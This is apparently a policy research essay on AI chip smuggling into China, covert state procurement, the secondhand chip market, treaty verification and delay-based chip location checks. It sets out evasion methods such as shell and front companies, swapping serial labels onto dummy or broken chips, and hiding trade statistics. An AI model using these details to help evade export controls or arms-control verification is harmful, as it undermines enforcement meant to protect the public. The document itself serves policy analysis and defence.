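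If all those chips physically arrived and none were already on Epoch's list, the known cases would come to about 520,000 H100e. That would mean either that investigators and reporters had found almost 80% of a total of 660,000, or that the total is much higher. But some of the chips may be ones that Megaspeed bought, which Epoch has partly counted. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) describes a Korean broadcast that said the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and gives no figure for how much hardware reached China. Two anonymous acquaintances are also weak evidence for a number this large.

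Trade statistics provide a way to check estimates of smuggling without assuming what share of it is detected. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers have to mislabel banned servers when they leave Malaysia but can declare them truthfully in China, where they are legal.

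Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, $3.2 billion would buy about 70,000 to 90,000 chips at the prices above. That would be 15% to 20% of Epoch's count moving through one country. This makes the lowest estimates harder to believe, but it can't show whether the real total is nearer to 300,000 or 1 million.

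SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a much higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on the firm's data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about ten kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. If the chips were all B200s, whose servers draw about 14 kilowatts, the total would be around 2 million H100e. Both numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. Even so, the figure is near or above the top of Epoch's interval, though it may cover most of an additional year of smuggling.

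### Smuggled chips as a share of computing power

The estimates of China's total computing power are firmer than those for smuggling, though not by much. ChinaTalk added up four sources:

| Source | Computing power (H100e) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
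| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published the next day, estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need for their workloads and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately, but both estimates are rough enough that some of the agreement is probably chance.

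On these figures, smuggled chips provide about 16% of the computing power China can use and 25% of the computing power inside the country. Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, roughly a third of China's total, and leaves out chips used remotely. Epoch's interval runs from about a fifth, which is still a lot for an illegal trade that barely existed in 2023, to more than half.

CNAS estimated much lower shares for 2024, with medians of 10% of the computing power China acquired for training models and 6% of what it acquired for running them. The intervals went up to 40% and 30%. The shares were lower partly because 2024 came before the surge in B200s. CNAS also counted much other hardware, including a million H20s and the 750,000 to 1.1 million Huawei chips that could be assembled from TSMC-made parts.

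Smuggled chips may matter more for training than these shares suggest. Among 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, CNAS found just two trained on Chinese chips. H20s, which make up about half of China's legal foreign supply measured in H100e, are better suited to running models than to training them. Chinese companies can also train models on chips they access remotely, but they do not control the buildings that house those chips.

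Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and comparable to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. But xAI runs its chips in a few very large clusters, while the smuggled chips went to many buyers, some of whom ordered only a few servers at a time.

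## What changes when a state directs the buying

As far as anyone knows, most smuggled chips went to buyers who wanted to make money or build products, and the smugglers expected a profit. If the Chinese government organized the buying for a covert program, China could probably import at least as many chips as commercial smuggling has brought in, because a state can do everything a private smuggler does and can also hire smugglers. The record of commercial smuggling is a much poorer guide to how many chips the program could keep secret. Smuggling totals include chips from the Super Micro case even though investigators eventually found the scheme, but a covert program exposed in the same way would have failed.

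### The 2023 scenarios and what happened

Grunewald and Aird wrote *AI chip smuggling into China* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, in October 2023, before most of this smuggling took place. They estimated how many chips could reach China in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle them on a large scale. "Linked" included groups that the state only tacitly endorsed.

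In their first scenario, shell companies in about ten countries place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 distributors, expected the number to grow by a factor of 1.7, and assumed that 60% would be selling to smugglers at any time. Each of those would supply three shell companies buying 100 chips a year, and 2% of the chips would get lost on the way. Multiplying these central values gives:

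21 × 1.7 × 0.6 × 3 × 100 × 0.98 ≈ 6,300 chips

The reported median is only 1,500, so the simulation must have handled some inputs differently. In the second scenario, two real cloud companies act as fronts. Each buys 8,000 chips a year from Nvidia or a server maker and sends 80% of them to China. That comes to 12,800 chips a year, close to the reported median of 14,000.

Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips, with about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. This was lower than their estimate for the cloud scenario, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

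| | IAPS assumption or estimate for 2025 (95% interval) | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips smuggled in the year | 5,500 (150–200,000) | 280,000 (Epoch AI; 90% interval 110,000–751,000) |
| Chips one shell company buys in a year | 100 (10–1,000) | 480 in Hao Global's first order |
| Chips one cloud front buys in a year | 8,000 (1,000–60,000) | About 28,000–36,000 for Company-1, averaged over two years |
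| Share of its chips a front diverts | 80% (40–99%) | "Most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction, prosecutors allege |

Epoch AI's median for 2025 is about 50 times the IAPS estimate, and even the bottom of its interval is 20 times as high. Grunewald and Aird were much more accurate about geography. Their list of likely transit countries included Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, which recur in the later prosecutions.

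Grunewald and Aird's estimates were too low partly because US policy changed. When they wrote, Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800, and they guessed that a large enough supply of those chips would almost eliminate smuggling of better ones. BIS restricted both chips later that month. Grunewald and Aird also expected cloud fronts to avoid orders large enough to make the news, but Company-1 spent about $2.5 billion.

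The IAPS estimate assumed a deliberate effort by people linked to the state. Private smugglers seem to have far exceeded that estimate without such an effort. Either the state was doing more than the public knows, or the chips were much easier to buy than Grunewald and Aird thought. Both explanations suggest that a state program could import more than their paper implied.

### How much the Chinese state was involved

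In 2023 CNAS judged that independent entrepreneurs were driving the trade more than state-backed networks. It had little information, but most cases since have fit that judgment. All the diversion cases Epoch AI knew of went through middlemen. However, dealers are visible because they want customers, while a buyer that runs its own scheme has no reason to advertise. The lack of a known state-run scheme is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

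There is much better evidence that the Chinese state buys restricted chips. In 2024, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes over 540 military and government records from 2019 through 2025 that name specific AI chips. The buyers include every major branch of the armed forces, and 177 records name the A100. Some of the purchases predate the controls.

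In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 machines from a listed Chinese distributor for about $55 million. At roughly $116,000 each, the machines probably held fewer or older chips than the eight-H100 servers for which dealers in China were asking $300,000 in 2024. Even with eight chips per machine, the cluster would have had about 3,800.

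The records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but do not show that the chips were delivered, according to the New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). An Nvidia spokesman told the newspaper that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and called the idea that it relies on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly".

Some of the Chinese military's public tenders for Nvidia chips failed after the United States imposed export controls. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the military's cyber force, had to relist some requests in another form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the Times that the military needed about a year to adapt. It accepted lower specifications and began buying through new kinds of companies, including shells.

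At least some important military institutes seem to have depended on the same market as everyone else. The Jiangnan Institute would have been an obvious recipient if Beijing had had a good secret channel for importing chips in those years. More sensitive buyers may have had such a channel. Some purchasers' names are concealed in official procurement data, which, according to The Wire China, usually indicates a sensitive organization under state control.

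Suspicions about Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, are the main reason to think Chinese intelligence was involved. According to *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal* (Scribner, 2026), the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to learn about Jensen Huang and influence his views on selling AI chips to Chinese companies. China denies this. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe she obtained trade secrets, and it is unclear what information, if any, she gave Beijing.

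No court or US agency has publicly found that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Jensen Huang Resigns From Nvidia; 8-K Gives No Reason* (2026) calls the reports unproven.

Even if the Times is right about her recruitment, her reported task was to gather information and influence Nvidia's chief executive. That could help China get more chips legally, but it is different from directing a smuggling operation. A letter that Senator Cotton's office released in October 2025 describes other oddities at Megaspeed, including near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and executives based mostly in China. These are good reasons to investigate, but they would also fit a private company with few employees that rents chips to Chinese customers.

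The most direct allegation of state involvement is still the FBI official's remark that EarthMade's owner sold his technology to the Chinese government. The public evidence so far supports the view that the Chinese state buys smuggled chips and tolerates the trade, but not that it runs the trade.

### What a state could add

A state that organized its own imports could pay less for chips than dealers charge. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling through a cloud front would add only about 3% to the cost of each chip if the smugglers just covered their expenses, which the two thought likely if the Chinese state ran the operation. Shell companies would add about 25%. The 1,600 servers for a large training run would then cost $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion, compared with $1.8 billion at the June 2026 price in China. These estimates are very uncertain, and the same paper's volume forecasts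 were far too low, but the price difference is large enough that a state could run a very inefficient operation and still save money.

CNAS estimated that AI chip smugglers could already spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the AI chip controls. Extra money from a state would help less when chips are scarce, because the state can outbid other buyers but cannot make Nvidia produce more.

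A government can also wait longer than a private smuggler, who has to sell chips before newer ones make them less valuable. It could run a front company as an honest cloud business for a year or two. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that such a front could go unnoticed for years. However, chip performance per dollar roughly doubles every two years, so a program that waits too long will have old chips.

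State control of customs would help smugglers only modestly. Grunewald and Aird argue that smugglers with state support would face no obstacle on the Chinese side of the border, leaving only the exporting country's checks, but commercial smugglers already have much of this advantage because they can declare banned servers truthfully when they enter China. The state could help more by hiding the traffic afterwards. China's own import figures exposed the gap with Malaysia's export records, and Beijing could stop publishing such figures or alter them.

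Diplomatic cover probably matters even less. Grunewald and Aird mention in a footnote that states can sometimes avoid customs with diplomatic bags, but they are unsure whether this could work for large volumes or heavy servers. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms, so 29,000 H100s would weigh about 450 tonnes. An embassy could not receive that much without attracting attention.

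Intelligence services could recruit employees at a server maker, create convincing false identities, and perhaps warn a front company that investigators were coming. Private smugglers have allegedly managed some of this already. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme involved a board member and a warehouse full of dummy servers. So professional spies might increase the number of chips obtained only modestly, but they could make a scheme last longer.

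A state can protect middlemen after they are exposed. Alice Huang is living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials, according to an anonymous source cited in *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (The Business Times, 2026). Whatever her role was, American investigators would have trouble questioning her there. Hsu, by contrast, lived in Texas and pleaded guilty.

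Front companies are also easy to replace, whereas finding another insider like a Super Micro board member would take much longer. Setting up a shell takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, according to CNAS, while uncovering what it does can take years. Among the Chinese military's suppliers, WireScreen found one-employee companies that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer, and food traders that became chip distributors in a day.

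Unlike a private smuggler, the Chinese government can also order companies in China to hand over chips that are already there. Officials may know where some of them are, since one of the Shanghai companies described its banned servers to a leasing firm owned by a government agency. The equivalent of 29,000 H100s is only about 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Taking chips this way would avoid a new trail of foreign purchases, although the companies that lost them would know.

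### What secrecy would cost

Commercial smugglers have mostly had to avoid customs officers, company compliance staff and an understaffed BIS. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes US enforcement as reactive and says intelligence agencies help BIS only ad hoc. The agencies already have teams working on computing power and smuggling, and Lawfare suggests lending BIS about ten of their analysts would help considerably.

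Under a treaty, finding hidden AI projects would probably be a top priority for the other parties' intelligence services. They could use intercepted messages, informants and satellite images, and would not need evidence that holds up in court. Methods that worked against BIS might not work against them. Still, looking inside China is hard. CNAS thinks BIS would struggle to discover smuggled chips in Chinese military projects, partly because Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what it can investigate there.

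Dividing the purchases among many fronts would not necessarily make a program safer. If it used eleven companies the size of Hao Global, each with an independent 25% chance of exposure, the probability that all eleven stayed hidden would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. A single large front with the same chance of exposure would have a 75% probability of staying hidden, but a large front probably attracts more attention. The 25% is only illustrative, because it comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the share of smuggled chips detected, which is not the same as the risk to each company.

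The exposure of one small front would matter less if its staff knew nothing about the program, but keeping them ignorant is hard because somebody has to coordinate deliveries, pay the companies and decide what to buy. The Gatekeeper group had 20 to 30 people in one chat, and a covert program would want far fewer. A reviewer of the IAPS paper thought even a commercial scheme might have trouble finding capable executives willing to run a front. Grunewald and Aird doubted this would be a serious limit, and later cases suggest they were right about commercial smuggling. But a covert program needs people who can keep quiet for years, which smugglers don't usually require.

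Buying enough chips for a working cluster makes the purchase harder to keep secret. Training works best on thousands of matching chips with fast networking equipment, and the simplest way to get them is one large order. Large orders attract inspections, as the $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company did. CNAS, citing The Information, reports that the broker had helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company and rent data center space there, so that the chips would be somewhere plausible if Nvidia's staff visited. A real cloud company would attract less suspicion, since it would normally order switches and cables along with its servers. But Grunewald and Aird thought a front might have to keep at least half its chips if its suppliers watched for signs such as low power use. To send 13,000 B200s to China, it would then have to buy at least 26,000.

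The Chinese military's adaptations are of limited use here. WireScreen found that one branch had arranged to rent computing time from a commercial provider in China, which avoids the need to import chips itself. Other units lowered their specifications, which may be fine for cracking passwords or for small models but would be a serious handicap in a race to train the most capable ones.

The consequences of being caught would also change. At present, a Chinese buyer who is caught risks little more than losing a supplier or being put on a US blacklist. Grunewald and Aird thought public evidence of state-backed smuggling might damage China's international standing, but noted that smuggling into Russia had not seemed to do Russia much additional harm. Under a treaty, the other parties could respond by resuming their own AI programs, which would defeat the purpose of cheating. A government that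 feared this might settle for a few thousand chips from its safest channel, even if it could import fifty thousand.

### Smaller states

CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, despite US sanctions. The price of about $33,000 each suggests H100s or something similar. At that rate, Russia would need about 19 months to get 29,000, which would be slow for a leading AI company but workable for a covert program that can wait.

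Russia also depends on other countries more than China does. Shipments of US chips from Hong Kong and mainland China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, though most were ordinary chips. Russia would lose one of its best routes if China joined a treaty and enforced it. But if China joined and ignored the smuggling, Russia might get chips more easily than the American prosecutions suggest.

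Outside researchers learned a lot about Russia's chip imports from parts in Russian weapons that Ukrainian soldiers collected. That method would not help with AI chips in a data center, which never reach a battlefield.

Iran and North Korea have more experience of covert state procurement. Both smuggled in dual-use goods to build their nuclear programs, violating export controls and UN sanctions. Grunewald and Aird, as well as CNAS, use this as a precedent for AI chips. It shows that a poor and heavily sanctioned state can keep a procurement network going for years. Both countries also have less international standing to lose than China.

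AI chips are easier to smuggle than nuclear material because they are safe to carry and radiation detectors can't find them. But their source is easier to watch, because almost all the best AI chips come from a few American designers, while nuclear goods come from many suppliers. A state can also learn to make its own centrifuges from smuggled designs and parts, but neither Iran nor North Korea could make an H100 that way. They would have to keep smuggling chips as the ones they had wore out or became outdated.

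Money would be a constraint for North Korea. At list price, 1,600 servers would cost $0.9 billion, which is small for China, but North Korea's entire economy is probably only in the tens of billions of dollars. Iran could afford the chips more easily, but it would still have to find suppliers and engineers without a domestic AI industry near the size of China's.

Smaller states also have fewer places to hide the hardware. China has many large data centers and makes its own AI chips, so a covert program there could mix smuggled chips with domestic ones or avoid smuggling altogether. It could also pass off 1,600 B200 servers as part of another company's expansion. The same servers would be harder to hide in North Korea, because they would need about 22 megawatts before cooling, electricity is scarce there, and foreign analysts study satellite images of new construction.

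## Retired and secondhand data-center chips

A covert program could also buy used chips, since data centers replace their AI chips every few years and most of the old ones still work. Secondhand chips seem to have played only a small part in smuggling so far, because the cheap ones are slow and the fast ones are mostly still with their first owners. The supply will grow a lot from about 2028, when the H100s that Nvidia sold in 2023 and 2024 start to leave their first data centers. An agreement that tracked only new chips would not cover these H100s.

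### Where old chips go

A company usually moves an old chip to less demanding work of its own first. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* describes a typical life as one or two years of training new models, two years of answering users' requests, and two more of running non-urgent batch jobs. During this time the chip is listed in the owner's inventory and accounts, which outsiders can't see.

The large cloud companies sell many of their retired chips to disposal firms, which test them, erase any data and resell them. The buyers are mainly neoclouds, but also include smaller companies and research institutes. Some disposal firms are certified for responsible recycling and data erasure, but this certification does not show who will own a chip after further resales.

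Chips that secure a loan are easier to trace, because the lender has good reason to know where they are. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that the neocloud CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023. A leasing company has the same reason to track chips it expects to get back. But loans like CoreWeave's usually run for three to five years, and the lender can lose track of the chips once the borrower has repaid.

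Sales through brokers and online listings are harder to trace. In May 2026 the hardware vendor Edgevana (2026) offered 7,840 H100s in three lots, including pre-owned ones. It also listed 368 pre-owned H200s, ready to ship from a location it would reveal only under a nondisclosure agreement. A new resale exchange that vets both sides of each deal complained in a press release carried by Fortune (2026) that the broker market has no fast way to verify companies' identities. The exchange is advertising its own service, but the complaint is plausible. Broken chips are sold for parts or scrap, and recyclers have little reason to record serial numbers.

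US export rules apply to all these sales, so an A100 needs a licence for China whether it is new or six years old. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) says that a data center operator that knowingly buys chips exported without a required licence breaks the rules, even if the chips were already abroad. Licences under the January 2026 rule restrict resale by the Chinese recipient, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that chips can be redirected after import and that checking for this inside China is very hard.

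Exporters generally have to keep their records for only five years. They can therefore start discarding records of 2022 sales in 2027, just as many of those chips change hands.

### Supply, age and price

The V100 was Nvidia's top data-center chip before the A100. The sales figures below are estimates from Epoch AI, and the prices are for single chips in 2026.

| Chip | Units sold | Used price |
| --- | --- | --- |
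| V100 | About 0.9 million in total | $60 |
| A100 | 700,000 in 2022, 190,000 in 2023 | $1,900–$18,900 |
| H100 and H200 | 890,000 in 2023, 2.7 million in 2024 | $18,500–$30,000 (H100) |

The V100 total is the roughest because it comes from an older Epoch AI series that measures computing power. I have to convert that to a number of chips, at 125 trillion operations a second per chip.

That series also implies more than twice as many A100-class chips in 2022 as the newer estimate does, so the V100 figure could be far off.

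The A100 prices vary so much because they mix different versions of the chip and different kinds of seller. The lowest comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which collected eBay listings for the version with 40 gigabytes of memory. The highest is a reseller's asking price for an 80-gigabyte card.

Cloud companies' accounts give a rough idea of when they replace servers. Microsoft and Google write off servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025. Servers can stay in use longer than that. Microsoft's Azure retired its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after the chip's launch. The investor Michael Burry argues that the chips' real economic life is only two or three years, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year.

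The market has not supported Burry's view so far. In spring 2026, customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and owners don't retire chips they can rent out. That could change quickly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale values collapse, rather than decline gradually, when new supply arrives faster than buyers for older chips can absorb it.

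Reported chip failure rates vary widely. Chips in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average and failed at a rate of roughly 30% a year, according to *GATE* (2025). Meta had 148 chip failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, or about 6% a year. Philpot gives 9%, probably because that figure includes memory faults, which Meta counted separately. Cao and colleagues lost one of 128 secondhand V100s in a year, but they had stress-tested the chips first and removed the weak ones.

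If 6% of the chips failed each year, half of a hidden stockpile would still work after 11 years, compared with about two years at Titan's failure rate.

### Following one year's chips to age five

Nobody publishes figures for how many retired chips end up with an unknown owner. The calculation below estimates that number for the A100s sold in 2022, which will be five years old in 2027. Only the first row is estimated from data; the three percentages are assumptions.

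| Step | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100s sold in 2022 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Share retired by age five | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Share of those resold in working order | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those with no recorded holder | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Chips with no recorded holder | 2,800 | 42,000 | 196,000 |
| Computing power (H100e) | 880 | 13,000 | 62,000 |

"Retired" here means the first owner has stopped using the chip. The central estimate of 40% reflects write-off periods of four to six years, but also Azure's longer service and the current shortage. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, which would allow a much higher share. The resale percentages are little more than guesses, since chips that are not resold may be broken, in storage or dismantled.

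Some evidence supports the last percentage. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, leaving 22% untraced. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5%, untraced. Resale makes tracing harder, so the central assumption is slightly above 22%.

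The low and high columns use the extreme value of every assumption, so the true values are probably well between them. In the central case, 6% of the original chips end up with no recorded holder. These chips total 13,000 H100e and would need about 220 days to complete the 10²⁶-operation training run described earlier, even if one buyer could collect them all.

The later generations matter more. If the same 6% applied to the H100s and H200s sold in 2023, about 53,000 would have no recorded holder by 2028. For those sold in 2024, the figure would be 160,000 by 2029, more than five times what that run needs.

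### How useful old chips are

The next table shows what the same 100-day run would take on each generation. It assumes every chip reaches 40% of its peak speed, which is generous to the older chips. The power figures exclude cooling and the rest of the server.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Chips needed | Power for the chips (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 125 | 16 | 230,000 | 69 |
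| A100 | 312 | 80 | 92,000 | 37 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 29,000 | 20 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 192 | 13,000 | 13 |

At $60 each, 230,000 V100s would cost only about $14 million. But that many chips is around a quarter of all the V100s ever sold, and they would draw more than five times as much power as B200s doing the same work. The extra power would make a covert program harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment, but have much more trouble with smaller ones.

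Old chips also exchange data more slowly. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from secondhand parts for about $22,000 in 2026 prices. Fast links connected the chips only in groups of four, and each pair of chips shared one network card for communicating beyond its group. On a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the cluster produced about 1,500 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with nearly 20,000 for eight H100s, and used roughly 30 times as much electricity per token. The test involved running a finished model, and training would put more strain on the links.

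A100s are a more serious option. Researchers still cite them in more papers than the H100 and H200 combined, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). But at the failure rate Meta experienced, a run on 92,000 A100s would have about 15 chip failures a day, any of which could interrupt training. A program would also need spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on one large system, projects that bigger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures.

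Secondhand H100s would avoid most of these problems, and matching ones are not hard to find. Barkr reports that eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than single cards, and a data center that closes a cluster can sell hundreds of identical servers together. Edgevana's 7,840 H100s were over a quarter of the number needed for the run. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used chips in July 2026, has had requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, so a covert buyer's order would not look unusual for its size alone. The buyer would still have to find enough switches and cables to join several lots into one cluster.

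Used chips would appeal to a covert program mainly because they are less closely tied to the manufacturer's sales records, and much less because of their price. At $18,500 to $30,000 each, 29,000 used H100s would cost $540 million to $870 million, compared with about $1 billion for new B200 servers at Cao and colleagues' price of $600,000 per server.

### Used chips in the known cases

There are few documented cases of used chips reaching restricted buyers. None of the twelve diversion cases on Epoch AI's list is labelled as involving used chips, and indictments rarely mention a chip's age. C4ADS found that Chinese institutions were still buying A100s in 2025, but the contracts it describes do not show whether the chips were new.

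Two of the American cases probably involved older stock. Janford Realtor's owners and partners allegedly exported 400 A100s. Epoch dates that case to 2024 or 2025, but its sales table lists no A100 sales in 2024. The 85 A100s in the offices of Benlin Yuan's company were worth about $7,800 each, the same as the cheapest refurbished A100s in Philpot's survey and well below the $12,000 that Epoch uses as the price of a new one. The chips could also have been unsold stock offered at a discount, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

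*Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, a Tom's Hardware article citing DIGITIMES, is the clearest report of reuse. It says companies in China have been stripping secondhand A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into systems for running AI models. The article does not explain how the chips entered China, and some of the A100s may have arrived legally before October 2022.

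### Old stock under a new agreement

Scher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that chips already sold are worth tracking down even if new ones will soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

That reply is persuasive if the limit on training is low. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the run in the example here. The 42,000 A100s in the central case could reach that limit in a little over two days, and the 2,800 in the low case could reach it in about a month. The computation needed for a given level of ability has also been falling about threefold each year, so a stock of old chips could become more useful even as some wear out. The draft would restrict AI research partly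 to slow this trend.

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100e, move it into declared facilities and submit a register with serial numbers where available. Officials would check the declarations against sales records from chip designers and server makers. This should work well for large clusters with honest owners, but less well for a chip that has been resold twice. The draft also allows two years to register the smallest covered clusters.

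Groups of chips totaling 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) or less could stay outside the system. That is about 50 A100s or 126 V100s, so the secondhand cluster that Cao and colleagues built for $22,000 would barely exceed the limit. Parties would have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone combining exempt groups into a larger cluster. The drafters expect few loose chips to remain once all clusters are registered, but the growing resale market makes that less certain.

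The rules for retired chips would be stricter. A broken or surplus chip would count as working until international officials had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests also restricting data-center chips to factories, data centers, storage, declared elimination facilities and brief transit between them. Inspectors could then treat a large stock anywhere else as a violation without having to prove what the chips were for.

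Inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that countries declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chips would be harder to supervise because, unlike those facilities, they are easy to move. Destruction also proves only that the chips presented to inspectors no longer exist. A state could hand over broken chips carrying the serial numbers of working ones, much as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly moved labels onto dummy servers, and inspectors cannot check a broken chip's identity electronically. They would need physical markings that are hard to copy and a reliable record of how many chips there were originally.

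*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes checking random samples of chips from manufacture through destruction. It acknowledges that existing chips would be a challenge, though inspectors might be able to find out retroactively where many of them are and who owns them.

Governments could also buy old chips. Scher and colleagues suggest paying a reduced price for broken ones so that nobody repairs them for an unmonitored facility. Buying working ones would also be affordable. At the $5,800 that Cao and colleagues give for a used 80-gigabyte A100, the 42,000 in the central case would cost about $240 million, although prices would rise once governments started bidding. A buy-back would leave fewer chips for a covert program to buy, but it would not remove chips the program already had, because a state that wanted to keep them would not sell.

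## How delay-based location verification works

Delay-based location verification checks whether an AI chip is still in a permitted country without anyone visiting the data center. The chip proves its identity electronically, which a broken chip can't do, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100, Nvidia offers its own version, and Congress may soon require some kind of location check for exported chips.

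### From a reply to a distance

The checks come from landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign messages in a way that others can verify but can't imitate. Security engineers call this kind of proof attestation.

An unsigned technical outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors, sets out most of the procedure. In simplified form, a check works like this:

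1. A landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against a certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the system combines their results.

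The number has to be new each time, or an accomplice near the landmark could send a reply the chip had signed earlier. The landmark keeps the shortest time because congestion can only slow a reply down, so the fastest reply is closest to the true travel time.

The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so the distance d between the landmark and the chip is limited by:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Light travels about 300,000 kilometers a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fiber. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds at most 150 kilometers to the possible distance in a vacuum, or 100 in fiber.

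Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A round trip between a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai takes at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and about 38 in fiber. If the chip's signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the landmark's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be in Shanghai or anywhere else in mainland China.

| Reply time to Singapore | Maximum distance, fiber | Maximum distance, vacuum | Rules out Shanghai? |
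| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Only if the signal went through fiber |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | No |

A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location. A chip across the street from the landmark could take 50 milliseconds to answer because of a poor connection or because its owner deliberately delayed the reply. The chip's computing time also adds to the delay. If it needed 5 milliseconds to sign the number, the vacuum limit would grow by 750 kilometers.

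Connections can be slow even when no one is faking a chip's location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which the unsigned outline builds on, reports that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average. A round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away, took 349. Internet traffic often takes long detours because its routes follow commercial agreements between network companies.

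A practical system therefore requires the chip's owner to show that the chip is not in a forbidden country. A fast enough reply from the chip does this. If the reply is too slow or never arrives, the chip might be in a forbidden country, and somebody has to investigate.

### Fiber speed or vacuum speed

Whether a check works can depend on which of the two speeds it uses. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. The measured one-way time between data centers in the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds. At fiber speed, the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, so it is not in China. For a chip in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 kilometers, so the system would flag it.

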